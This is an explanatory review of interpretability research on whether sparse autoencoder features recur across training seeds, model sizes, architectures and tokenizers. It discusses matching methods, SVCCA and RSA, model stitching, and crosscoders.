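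Related features are a more serious concern. A/1 has at least four features for Arabic and similar scripts. If B/1 lacked a counterpart to one of them, another Arabic feature in B/1 could still correlate moderately with it. The method also doesn't require one-to-one matches, so several features in A/1 may share a best match in B/1. And it only looks for matches to A/1's features, so a feature in B/1 that resembles nothing in A/1 would not lower the median.

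The comparison with neurons is also uneven. Each feature in A/1 had up to 4,096 possible partners, while each neuron had 512. The best match from a larger set tends to be closer, which may explain some of the gap between 0.72 and 0.46. The team's smallest dictionaries have 512 features, so matching a pair of those would have given each feature the same number of possible partners as each neuron.

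The median also doesn't show how poor the worst matches are. It could be 0.72 if every feature had a correlation near that value, or if slightly more than half had good matches and the rest had none. Huben (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, found such a split when comparing the directions in a dictionary of 1,024 features with those in two larger dictionaries. Many features had a best cosine near 1, and many others had one near 0.3. Bricken and colleagues suspected that very rare features partly explained this split, and they had excluded those features from their own analysis. If we count the 460 excluded features as unmatched, about 44% of the features in A/1 reach a correlation of 0.72, rather than half.

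The dictionaries also differed in their seeds and training tokens, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the models. A second dictionary trained on transformer A would have provided a baseline for how much two dictionaries disagree when the model is the same. That disagreement can be large. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports only 30% overlap between seeds in one test on Llama 3 8B. The median of 0.72 may therefore understate how similar the two transformers are.

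But some of the agreement may come from the text alone. Even the transformer with shuffled weights yielded many features for single tokens, such as "span". Two features active on every "span" and nothing else would match almost perfectly, whatever their models had learned. Matching the shuffled model's dictionary with B/1 would have shown how high the correlations can get without training.

Finally, both transformers learned from the same data. The PLOS ONE features, the best match among the pairs described here, also depend most obviously on that data. The feature in A is active on 0.02% of tokens, and the team inferred from this that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile is an abbreviation for a PLOS journal. Such a feature would not help a model trained on novels. Bricken and colleagues thought some of their features were very likely specific to the data set.

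Anthropic's public summary of October 2023, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, left out these limits. It described the features as "largely universal between different models" and suggested that lessons from one model may therefore generalize to others. The paper also reported "substantial universality", but called agreement between two seeds only its most minimal version.

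### Resemblances to earlier work

Bricken and colleagues noticed similar units in the literature, and the closest matches came from Anthropic's own earlier one-layer models with SoLU, an activation function meant to make neurons less polysemantic. Those models had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals, and the 512-feature dictionary for transformer A has a feature for each. This is useful evidence because the SoLU units were neurons rather than features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, so the dictionary method cannot have caused the resemblance.

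Other matches came from studies of larger language models. *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream* (Smith, 2023) used a dictionary to extract more than 3,000 features from the residual stream, most of them for single words or combined words. Bricken and colleagues found features similar to two of these, one for title case and one that Smith had labelled as German with a question mark. They also recognized a French feature and a "prime factors" feature from work by Gurnee and colleagues.

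The parallels were weaker with models trained on both images and text. Goh and colleagues had found neurons in such models that respond to geographical regions, particular people and emotions. Transformer A has features for Australia, Canada, Africa and Israel-Palestine, which predict place names in those regions where the grammar calls for one. The team said this "vaguely mirrors" the earlier finding about regions. The nearest equivalents to the neurons for people worked only in very narrow contexts, such as predicting the word after someone's name. The team found no clear equivalent to the emotion neurons.

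In these comparisons, the team matched units by what they appeared to respond to, without computing correlations. They drew the examples from dictionaries of several sizes, which gave them many thousands of features to search. The examples show that some features recur across architectures and training sets, but not what share of the dictionary does. The missing emotion features are equally hard to interpret, since a transformer with a single MLP layer may be too small to represent emotions the way a much larger model does.

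## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features when trained again?

Bricken and colleagues reported a median correlation of 0.72 between features from two transformers, but had no baseline from dictionaries trained on the same model. Later studies measured how much such dictionaries agree, but in other models. If two dictionaries for one model share 42% of their features, for example, then an overlap of 40% between two models is about as high as the method can show.

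### Matching two dictionaries for one model

The best-known test is *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, which Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose published in January 2025. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160m. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

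Since both dictionaries describe the same layer, Paulo and Belrose could compare their features by cosine similarity. They paired the features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has cosines of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has cosines of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1, its nearest neighbour, would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.65.

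They ran the algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which are the rows of W_e and largely determine when a feature is active. A feature counted as matched only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the best of 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15.

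By this rule, 42% of the features matched. The cosines formed two clusters, one high and one low, so most features had either a close counterpart or nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, and about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the other dictionaries, only about 1% would be unmatched, so some features must recur much more reliably than others. The 30% overlap mentioned in the last section came from the largest model they tested, Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features.

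### Are the unmatched features noise?

Paulo and Belrose tested whether the unmatched features were meaningless artifacts of training by having a language model describe each feature and measuring how well the description predicted which passages activate it. Features that recurred in more dictionaries had better scores on average, but many unmatched features also scored well. One of them, with a score of 0.87 out of 1, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with it and responded to word fragments, often in foreign text. A single training run therefore misses interpretable features that another run finds.

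However, a good description of a feature doesn't show that the model learned it, as the random transformers mentioned earlier suggest. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with copies that had random weights. The descriptions often scored about equally well for both, especially with the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when the team replaced each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. But the variety of tokens that activated a feature grew from layer to layer in the trained models, while it stayed low in the random ones.

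### Stable and unstable features

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how reliably each feature recurs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. For every feature in one SAE, they calculated a reappearance rate, which is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a feature whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. A feature with a counterpart in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.8.

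The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75. About half of the features were stable (defined as a rate of at least 0.95), and about a tenth were unstable (at most 0.05). When the team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though descriptions of the features could still score well. Reappearance rates therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one, which Heap and colleagues found description scores often fail to do. The result also shows that the text and the training procedure are not enough to make features stable.

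Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter by removing some from the reconstruction and measuring how much worse it became. They also fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the change in its next-token loss. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to be weaker, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the unstable features still had little effect on either measure, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could matter a great deal in a rare context without changing either measure much.

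Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Unstable features were typically described in terms of letter patterns, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable features included one for "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively.

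### Why 0.75 and 30% are not comparable

Both numbers are the average share of one dictionary's features that have a match in another, but the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Activations | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| Features per dictionary | 131,000 | 16,384 |
| Vectors that must be similar | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
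| Can two features have the same partner? | No | Yes |
| Average share matched | 30% | About 75% |

Requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to Hungarian matching, they got almost the same set of matched features. Requiring the encoders to match as well can make a large difference. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that up to 10% of the features in TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70m had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some feature in another dictionary, but fewer than 2% passed Paulo and Belrose's full rule.

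Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reported another high number, 0.80, for TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features on Pythia-160m. This is the average cosine between matched decoder vectors rather than a share of features, so it could mean that every pair had a cosine of 0.80, or that four fifths of the pairs were identical and the rest were at right angles. The team searched for the training settings that gave the highest value, so 0.80 shows what is achievable rather than what is usual. The average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the rarest.

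### How training choices affect the overlap

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well before its features have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched those from the full run under Paulo and Belrose's rule after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the full run.

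Even these figures may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights.

The sparsity rule strongly affects how many features recur. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK. This fits earlier results on GPT-2, including those in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which Paulo and Belrose cite as showing that over 90% of features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the pattern on GPT-2. With an L1 penalty and about 62 active features per token, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable. With TopK and 64 active features, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. However,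 the L1 dictionary's reconstruction was worse, explaining 83% of the variance compared with 89% for TopK. BatchTopK was almost identical to TopK.

Song and colleagues found the opposite order, with TopK scoring well above L1. They attribute the low score of their L1 dictionaries to many rarely active features, which match poorly and lower the average. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on how researchers tune them and count rare features.

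Allowing more active features per token lowered the overlap between training runs in experiments by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues. The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less. But when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 and rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160m.

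Jedryszek and Crook tried to make dictionaries more consistent by penalizing the size of the SAE's weights. Among features that survived training, the share that matched across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, the penalty eliminated about 90% of the dictionary. In one case, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so 35% would be about 600 features, compared with at most 330 without the penalty. The researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

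### One plane, many sets of features

When a feature does not reappear, the new dictionary may not capture that information, or it may divide it among its features differently.

As an example of the second case, suppose activations are spread evenly around a clock face. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs at least three features, drawn as arrows from the centre, to reach every point. One dictionary might have arrows pointing to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, and another to 2, 6 and 10. In each dictionary, every point lies on an arrow or between two neighbouring arrows, so both can rebuild it exactly with at most two active features.

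The first dictionary rebuilds a point at one o'clock, at a distance of 1 from the centre, with a strength of 1.15 on the 12 o'clock arrow and 0.58 on the 4 o'clock arrow. The second uses 1.15 on the 2 o'clock arrow and 0.58 on the 10 o'clock arrow. Both use the same number of active features and the same total strength. Other points favour one dictionary or the other, but the differences cancel out over the whole face, so training does not favour either one. Yet each arrow is 60 degrees from the nearest arrow in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so by the 0.7 rule the two dictionaries have no features in common, although they cover the same plane.

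If the activations instead clustered at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, the first dictionary would need only one active feature for each, so a sparsity penalty would favour it. Sparsity can therefore pick out one set of directions only where the activations cluster in this way.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this ambiguity in GPT-2. The decoder vectors of unstable features effectively occupied about 60% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable features. The main directions among one dictionary's unstable features also described another dictionary's unstable features well, even though the individual features did not match. But 60% of 768 is about 460 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap heavily. The team also trained a classifier to recognize one dictionary's unstable features from their directions.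 It worked about as well on other dictionaries, which is stronger evidence that unstable features tend to lie in the same region each time.

The team also built an artificial data set with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. All 20 features in the plane were built into the data, so features can fail to reappear even when the data have a definite set of underlying features. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the experiment shows one possible cause of instability, and that some unstable features in language models may have other causes.

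Concepts with more than one dimension could produce such regions in real models. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied several of these concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The days of the week lie on a loop, and colours lie on a curved surface where position depends on hue and lightness. When the team gradually moved activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" group to the centre of the "Thursday" group, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the model uses the positions in between.

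An SAE can represent such a shape with a small, fixed group of features that spans the whole shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture, or divide it into pieces with a separate feature for each, which they call shattering. In the five kinds of SAE they trained, they mostly found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution, where many overlapping features cover the shape. For calendar years, some features tracked the last digit and were active every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

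A loop can be cut into pieces in many ways, so Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds should produce different but equally valid dictionaries. This is plausible for days and colours, but less obviously applies to the unstable features in GPT-2, most of which responded to strings of letters.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, which they define as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its features cannot be broken into smaller parts).

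The test for completeness was to insert features one at a time from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and was now adding it twice. The larger dictionary contained both kinds of feature. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and no feature in a dictionary of 768 was similar to it. Small dictionaries therefore omit some information entirely and describe other information more coarsely.

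Larger dictionaries have a different problem. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can instead have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. A sparsity penalty favours this, although the nine features don't show that colour and shape are separate.

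To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The parts resembled features from a small dictionary trained directly on GPT-2, but on average they accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The list for Einstein would also fit other German physicists fairly well, so the feature may contain information that these parts leave out.

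These results are evidence against the conjecture in *Towards Monosemanticity* that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features. They also mean that one-to-one matching can fail to match a "blue square" feature in one model's dictionary with either "blue" or "square" in another's, even if both models represent colour and shape identically.

### Useful descriptions or a reproducible core?

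Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features of an SAE are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. If they are right, a feature missing from another model's dictionary is only weak evidence that the models differ.

The alternative is that a core of features recurs reliably, and that standard SAEs divide up the rest arbitrarily. The masking test, the comparison with a random GPT-2, and an experiment by Song and colleagues support this view. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with room for 160 features on artificial data made from 80 known features. The resulting dictionaries closely matched the known features, with an average cosine of 0.95, but matched one another less well, at 0.77, because each used its spare features differently.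 Two dictionaries can therefore differ even when a correct set of features exists and both have largely recovered it.

Song and colleagues also cite a theorem that any two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if reconstruction is perfect, the number of active features has a fixed limit and the data is sufficiently varied. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem explains why they can agree but does not guarantee that they will.

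There is good evidence that a core set of features recurs when sparse autoencoders are trained again, but nobody has determined exactly which features it includes. Membership depends partly on the extraction method. At one layer of one model, 52% of features recurred with TopK and 81% with an L1 penalty. The core is also defined across many training runs, so you can't tell from a single dictionary which of its features belong to it.

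Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary by pooling features from several others, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and training the result briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Researchers who compare two models could start from dictionaries like this one, or at least measure how much each model's features overlap between seeds with the same settings. Crosscoder features also depend on the seed, so the same precaution applies to them.

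The SAEs in such a baseline must start from different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, had started from the same seed. They warn that this shared seed probably explains part of an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

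## Do features recur across model sizes, families and architectures?

Two dictionaries for the same model disagree about many features, so a comparison between models has to measure how much more their dictionaries disagree. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured this for a transformer and a Mamba model in *Towards Universality* (2024). Mamba has no attention layers. It reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. Each block also has a short convolution, which mixes the current token with the few before it.

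### A transformer and a Mamba model

The team compared Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model that uses the same tokenizer and was trained on the same text, the Pile. They trained an SAE with an L1 penalty and 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 blocks and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on 1 million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature at any layer that correlated most strongly with it. They repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from a different seed and in a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia.

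| Where the team looked for matches to Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same model, new SAE seed | 0.81 |
| Pythia with a new model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing only the SAE seed lowers the feature correlation by 0.19 from a perfect match. Changing the model seed lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture by another 0.02. This suggests that much of the disagreement behind Bricken and colleagues' median of 0.72 also came from the SAEs. When Wang and colleagues matched Pythia's neurons with their nearest equivalents in Mamba, they found almost no similarity. They found slightly lower feature correlations with RWKV, a recurrent architecture, than with Mamba.

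More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. These matches are probably the least informative about what the models learned, because the features typically respond to a single token, such as a digit or punctuation mark, and such features appear even in dictionaries for untrained transformers.

Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most, so a moderate correlation can understate their similarity. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognizable pattern.

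To cancel this effect of complexity, the team subtracted each feature's best correlation in the second Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features, and the team concluded that these features are present in both architectures. But a feature with no good match in either model would also have a difference near zero.

Each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba and half as many in the second Pythia model, which could have raised the correlations with Mamba. However, the correlations were even higher when the team matched Mamba's features against Pythia's smaller set, which they attribute to Mamba having more layers of simple features. Matched features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so the match for a feature in layer 4 of Pythia would most likely be near layer 8 of Mamba.

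### The same algorithm, one position later

Two models can have similar features and still compute with them differently. Wang and colleagues therefore studied how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a good model predicts "B". Transformers do this with two attention heads. The first records at B's position that the previous token was A. When A appears again, the second head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, B.

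To find where Mamba retrieves B when A returns, researchers replaced the values along one path through the network with values from a run on altered text and measured how far the score for B fell. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10 points on average, while replacing it in any other layer did not lower the score by much more than 2. Mamba stores A and B together in the layer 17 state and uses it to retrieve B, much as a transformer does.

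However, Mamba stores the pair one position later than it could. The convolution can already combine A and B at B's position, but replacing the input to the state there had almost no effect, while replacing it at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. The team saw the same delay in a task where the model has to name the person who receives something, and they do not know why.

Such delays could also affect feature matching. If a feature activated one token later in one model than in the other, the correlation could be close to zero even though both models represented the same thing.

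### Do models arrange their features alike?

In a study released in 2024 and expanded in 2025, Lan and colleagues paired features from different models and then compared their geometry. They used dictionaries for the residual streams of several pairs of models, including Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two generations of Gemma with 2 billion parameters each, and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

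They filtered out punctuation and pairs with no top token in common, required a correlation of at least 0.1, and didn't let two features share a partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs.

Their main measure was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which works in four steps:

1. Put the decoder vectors of the paired features into two tables, one for each model, with partners in the same row.
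2. Reduce each table to its main directions of variation.
3. Find a weighted sum of the columns in each table such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows. Then find further sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own table.
4. Average these correlations.

The sums can use any weights, so rotating one of the models makes no difference, and the two streams can have different widths.

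Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead measures the distance between every pair of features in one model, does the same for their partners in the other model, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. The score is high if features that are close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

The scores were highest between middle layers. For layer 11 of the smaller Gemma 2 and layer 21 of the larger one, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Pairing the same features at random gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Even a Gemma model and its own fine-tuned version had an RSA of only 0.25, with an SVCCA of 0.84. The lowest layer of each model never scored significantly above random pairs. For layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, SVCCA was only 0.3, with 7% of pairs left after filtering.

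*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to the two sizes of Gemma 2 and got similar results. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layers 14 and 19, and RSA peaked at 0.22. Random pairs had an SVCCA of at most 0.034. This confirms that others can reproduce the scores, but it is not independent evidence of universality because the method and the two models are the same.

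### Does a high score mean that individual features match?

Neither measure checks whether the pairs are correct. Suppose two models place four features on a line in the same way, with Monday at 0, Tuesday at 1, red at 10 and blue at 11. If the pairs are correct, both measures give 1. Now suppose every pair is wrong because Monday is swapped with Tuesday, and red with blue, in one model's column. The two columns are (0, 1, 10, 11) and (1, 0, 11, 10). The SVCCA score is still 0.98, because with only one dimension it equals the correlation between the columns. RSA falls to 0.45.

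SVCCA can therefore be high even if the pairing only matches days with days and colours with colours. Random pairing does not rule this out, because it mixes days with colours and so scores low. The gap between 0.70 and 0.009 shows that the pairing contains a lot of information about the geometry, but not that each feature is paired with its counterpart.

Filtering also affects the score. Lan and colleagues compared two dictionaries for a single small model trained on children's stories. SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when they removed features that respond to full stops and padding, but did not change when they removed features for randomly chosen tokens. They suspect that punctuation features are easy to pair wrongly. One feature might respond to an exclamation mark after a name and another to an exclamation mark after a word about food, so both are active on the same token for different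 reasons.

This is a good reason to remove these pairs when studying geometry. But the filtered score is weak evidence of how much of a dictionary two models share, because it leaves out about 80% of the pairs. The random baseline uses the same surviving features, so filtering alone cannot explain why the correct pairing scores so much higher. Lan and colleagues claim only that some subspaces are similar, and say that many features seem to be specific to one SAE.

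The pairing also relies on little text. For Pythia, the team used 30,000 tokens, in which a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times. Tripling the text gave similar scores overall, but such a feature would still appear only about nine times, too few to tell closely related rare features apart.

The team also scored groups of features related to a topic. In Pythia, 24 pairs of emotion features had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the pairs within the group. The team had selected features whose strongest tokens included words from a list. The most common words in the smaller model's group were "free" and "pain", so the result may concern particular words more than emotions. Scores for small groups are also less reliable. In the Gemma comparison, 21 pairs of country features scored 0.39, not significantly above the shuffled average of 0.17.

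Son and colleagues found that features for nature and people together scored 0.63, while those for countries and people scored 0.03, below the average of 0.13 for shuffled pairs. They suggest that models rarely group countries with people during training. A few bad feature pairs could also explain the low score. For one pair of Pythia layers, Lan and colleagues initially got a score of 0.03, which rose to 0.35 when they stopped letting several features share a partner.

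### Carrying features across with a linear map

Another approach trains only one dictionary, which avoids the disagreement between dictionaries. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map, plus a constant offset, from one model's residual stream to another's. They trained a second map in the opposite direction, with a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other. They tested pairs of models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families.

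Model stitching runs the first layers of one model, maps their output into another model, and uses that model's later layers to complete the prediction. Stitching GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, close to GPT-2 Small's own 3.07 but worse than GPT-2 Medium's 2.77. The larger model's later layers could evidently use the smaller model's output, but they could not recover information missing from it. Stitching worked less well in the other families. Stitching the smaller Gemma into the larger one gave a loss of 3.28, while neither model's own loss was above 2.52.

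Chen and colleagues also used the maps to transfer a whole dictionary to the larger model. They mapped an activation down to the smaller model, applied its SAE, and mapped the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear apart from an offset, combining them with the SAE's matrices gives an ordinary SAE for the larger model. Each new decoder vector is the old one multiplied by the matrix of the upward map.

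The transferred dictionaries reconstructed activations much less accurately than the originals. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2 and from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, partly because a dictionary from a smaller model can only cover as many dimensions as that model has. But for Pythia, training that started from the transferred dictionary reached high levels of reconstruction with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, even counting the computation used for the maps.

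The team computed the attribution similarity between each original feature and its transferred version to see which features transferred best. They also had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, for example turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed a feature as structural if it was active on all versions, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and as semantic otherwise, such as a feature for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

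Steering is a stricter test because it shows whether the second model responds to a particular direction. The team found directions that make Gemma 2 answer in another language by taking the difference between its average activations on that language and on English. They then mapped these directions from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Language | Answers in that language with the larger model's own direction | With the transferred direction |
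|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |

A feature that fails to transfer may still exist in both models. The smaller model's own Greek direction produced Greek answers 85% of the time, so both models had a working direction for Greek even though the map did not take one to the other. Transfer worked better for languages that are more common in OpenWebText, the web pages the team used to train the maps, so the map may have had too little Greek to learn from.

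### Different tokenizers and different text

In the comparisons so far, the two models share a tokenizer and often their training text as well, which makes similar features less surprising.

The text used to train the dictionaries can also affect the result, even for a single model. Lan and colleagues compared public Pythia-70m dictionaries trained on the Pile with their own, which were trained on far less text from another collection, and found almost no similarity in two of the layers. Peng and colleagues found more overlap between dictionaries trained on different kinds of text. When they counted only pairs in which neither feature had another possible match, the overlap fell only slightly, to between 25% and 57%.

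Comparing models trained on different languages would be a much harder test of universality. Zhou and Salhan (2025) proposed such a test in *Linguistic Universals*, using Goldfish, a collection of small models each trained on a single language. The models don't share a vocabulary, so Zhou and Salhan planned to give them translations of the same sentences and correlate features across sentences instead of tokens. They expected to find shared features for punctuation and numerals, but published only the design.

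One of the proposed baselines, shuffling the order of one model's features before matching, would not work because the Hungarian algorithm would find the same partners again. The other, shuffling the sentences so that translations no longer line up, would show how much correlation arises by chance.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because the models use different tokenizers, they compared activations only where tokens from all four models ended at the same point in the text. If one model split a word into "un" and "believable" and another into "unbeliev" and "able", for example, they compared activations only at the end of the word.

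The team trained a separate SAE for each model, matched the features by correlation, and compared the 50 positions where each feature was most active. Matched features shared a median of 15 of these 50 positions, compared with almost none expected by chance. The median correlation, calculated from other figures they report, is about 0.44, well below the average of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba.

Differences in tokenizers and training data may explain the contrasting results, but the experiments also differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues searched every layer, including the early ones, where simple features are common. Ognev and colleagues used one late layer per model. They also trained their dictionaries repeatedly on only 3.9 million positions, and features had barely begun to stabilize at about that amount in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. To separate these effects, researchers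 would need to compare two dictionaries trained with the same settings on one of the four models.

Ognev and colleagues propose training a single dictionary for all four models, and Kim, Mun and Han (2026) propose the same for another set of models in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. A shared dictionary raised the median overlap from 15 to 37 of 50, although part of the increase comes from training that rewards agreement between the models.

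## How does a crosscoder compare two models?

Most of the comparisons so far matched features between two separately trained dictionaries, so differences between training runs added noise. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength on each token, shared by both models, and a separate decoder vector for each model.

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in October 2024. They note that training separate SAEs and grouping features with similar activity could in theory give the same result. They expected this to be difficult because SAE training is partly random, and wrote that crosscoders "bake in" the grouping. The result still depends on the random seed used to train the crosscoder.

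### One strength, two decoder vectors

To compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, researchers run the same text through both and record each model's activation at a chosen layer for every token. Call these activations x_base and x_ft. The crosscoder then processes each pair in three steps:

1. Multiply each activation by that model's own encoder matrix, and add the two results and a bias.
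2. Apply ReLU, which leaves one strength per feature.
3. Rebuild each activation from these strengths, using that model's own decoder vectors.

In symbols:

f = ReLU(W_base x_base + W_ft x_ft + b)

x̂_base = c_base + f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … + f_m p_m

x̂_ft = c_ft + f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + f_m q_m

Here pᵢ is feature i's decoder vector for the base model, qᵢ is its decoder vector for the fine-tuned model, and c_base and c_ft are fixed offsets. Since each model has its own matrices and vectors, the two activations can have different widths.

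For example, suppose x_base = (2, 0) and x_ft = (2.2, 1), and both offsets are zero. Feature 1 has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models. Its encoder adds half of the first entry of x_base to half of the first entry of x_ft and has a bias of −0.1, so its strength is 1.0 + 1.1 − 0.1 = 2.0. Feature 2 has the decoder vector (0, 0) in the base model and (0, 1) in the fine-tuned model. Its encoder uses only the second entry of x_ft and also has a bias of −0.1, so its strength is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

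The reconstructions are (2.0, 0) for the base model and (2.0, 0.9) for the fine-tuned model. The first is exact. The second has a squared error of 0.05, mostly because the strength of 2.0 is slightly too low for the fine-tuned model.

The loss has the same two parts as that of an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty:

Loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_ft − x̂_ft‖² + λ × sum over all features of fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

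Lindsey and colleagues first used the method across the layers of a single 18-layer model, with one decoder vector per layer. They normalized each layer's activations separately so that all layers would contribute comparably to the loss. Otherwise, a layer with activation vectors three times as long as another's could have squared errors nine times as large, and training would mostly reduce that layer's errors.

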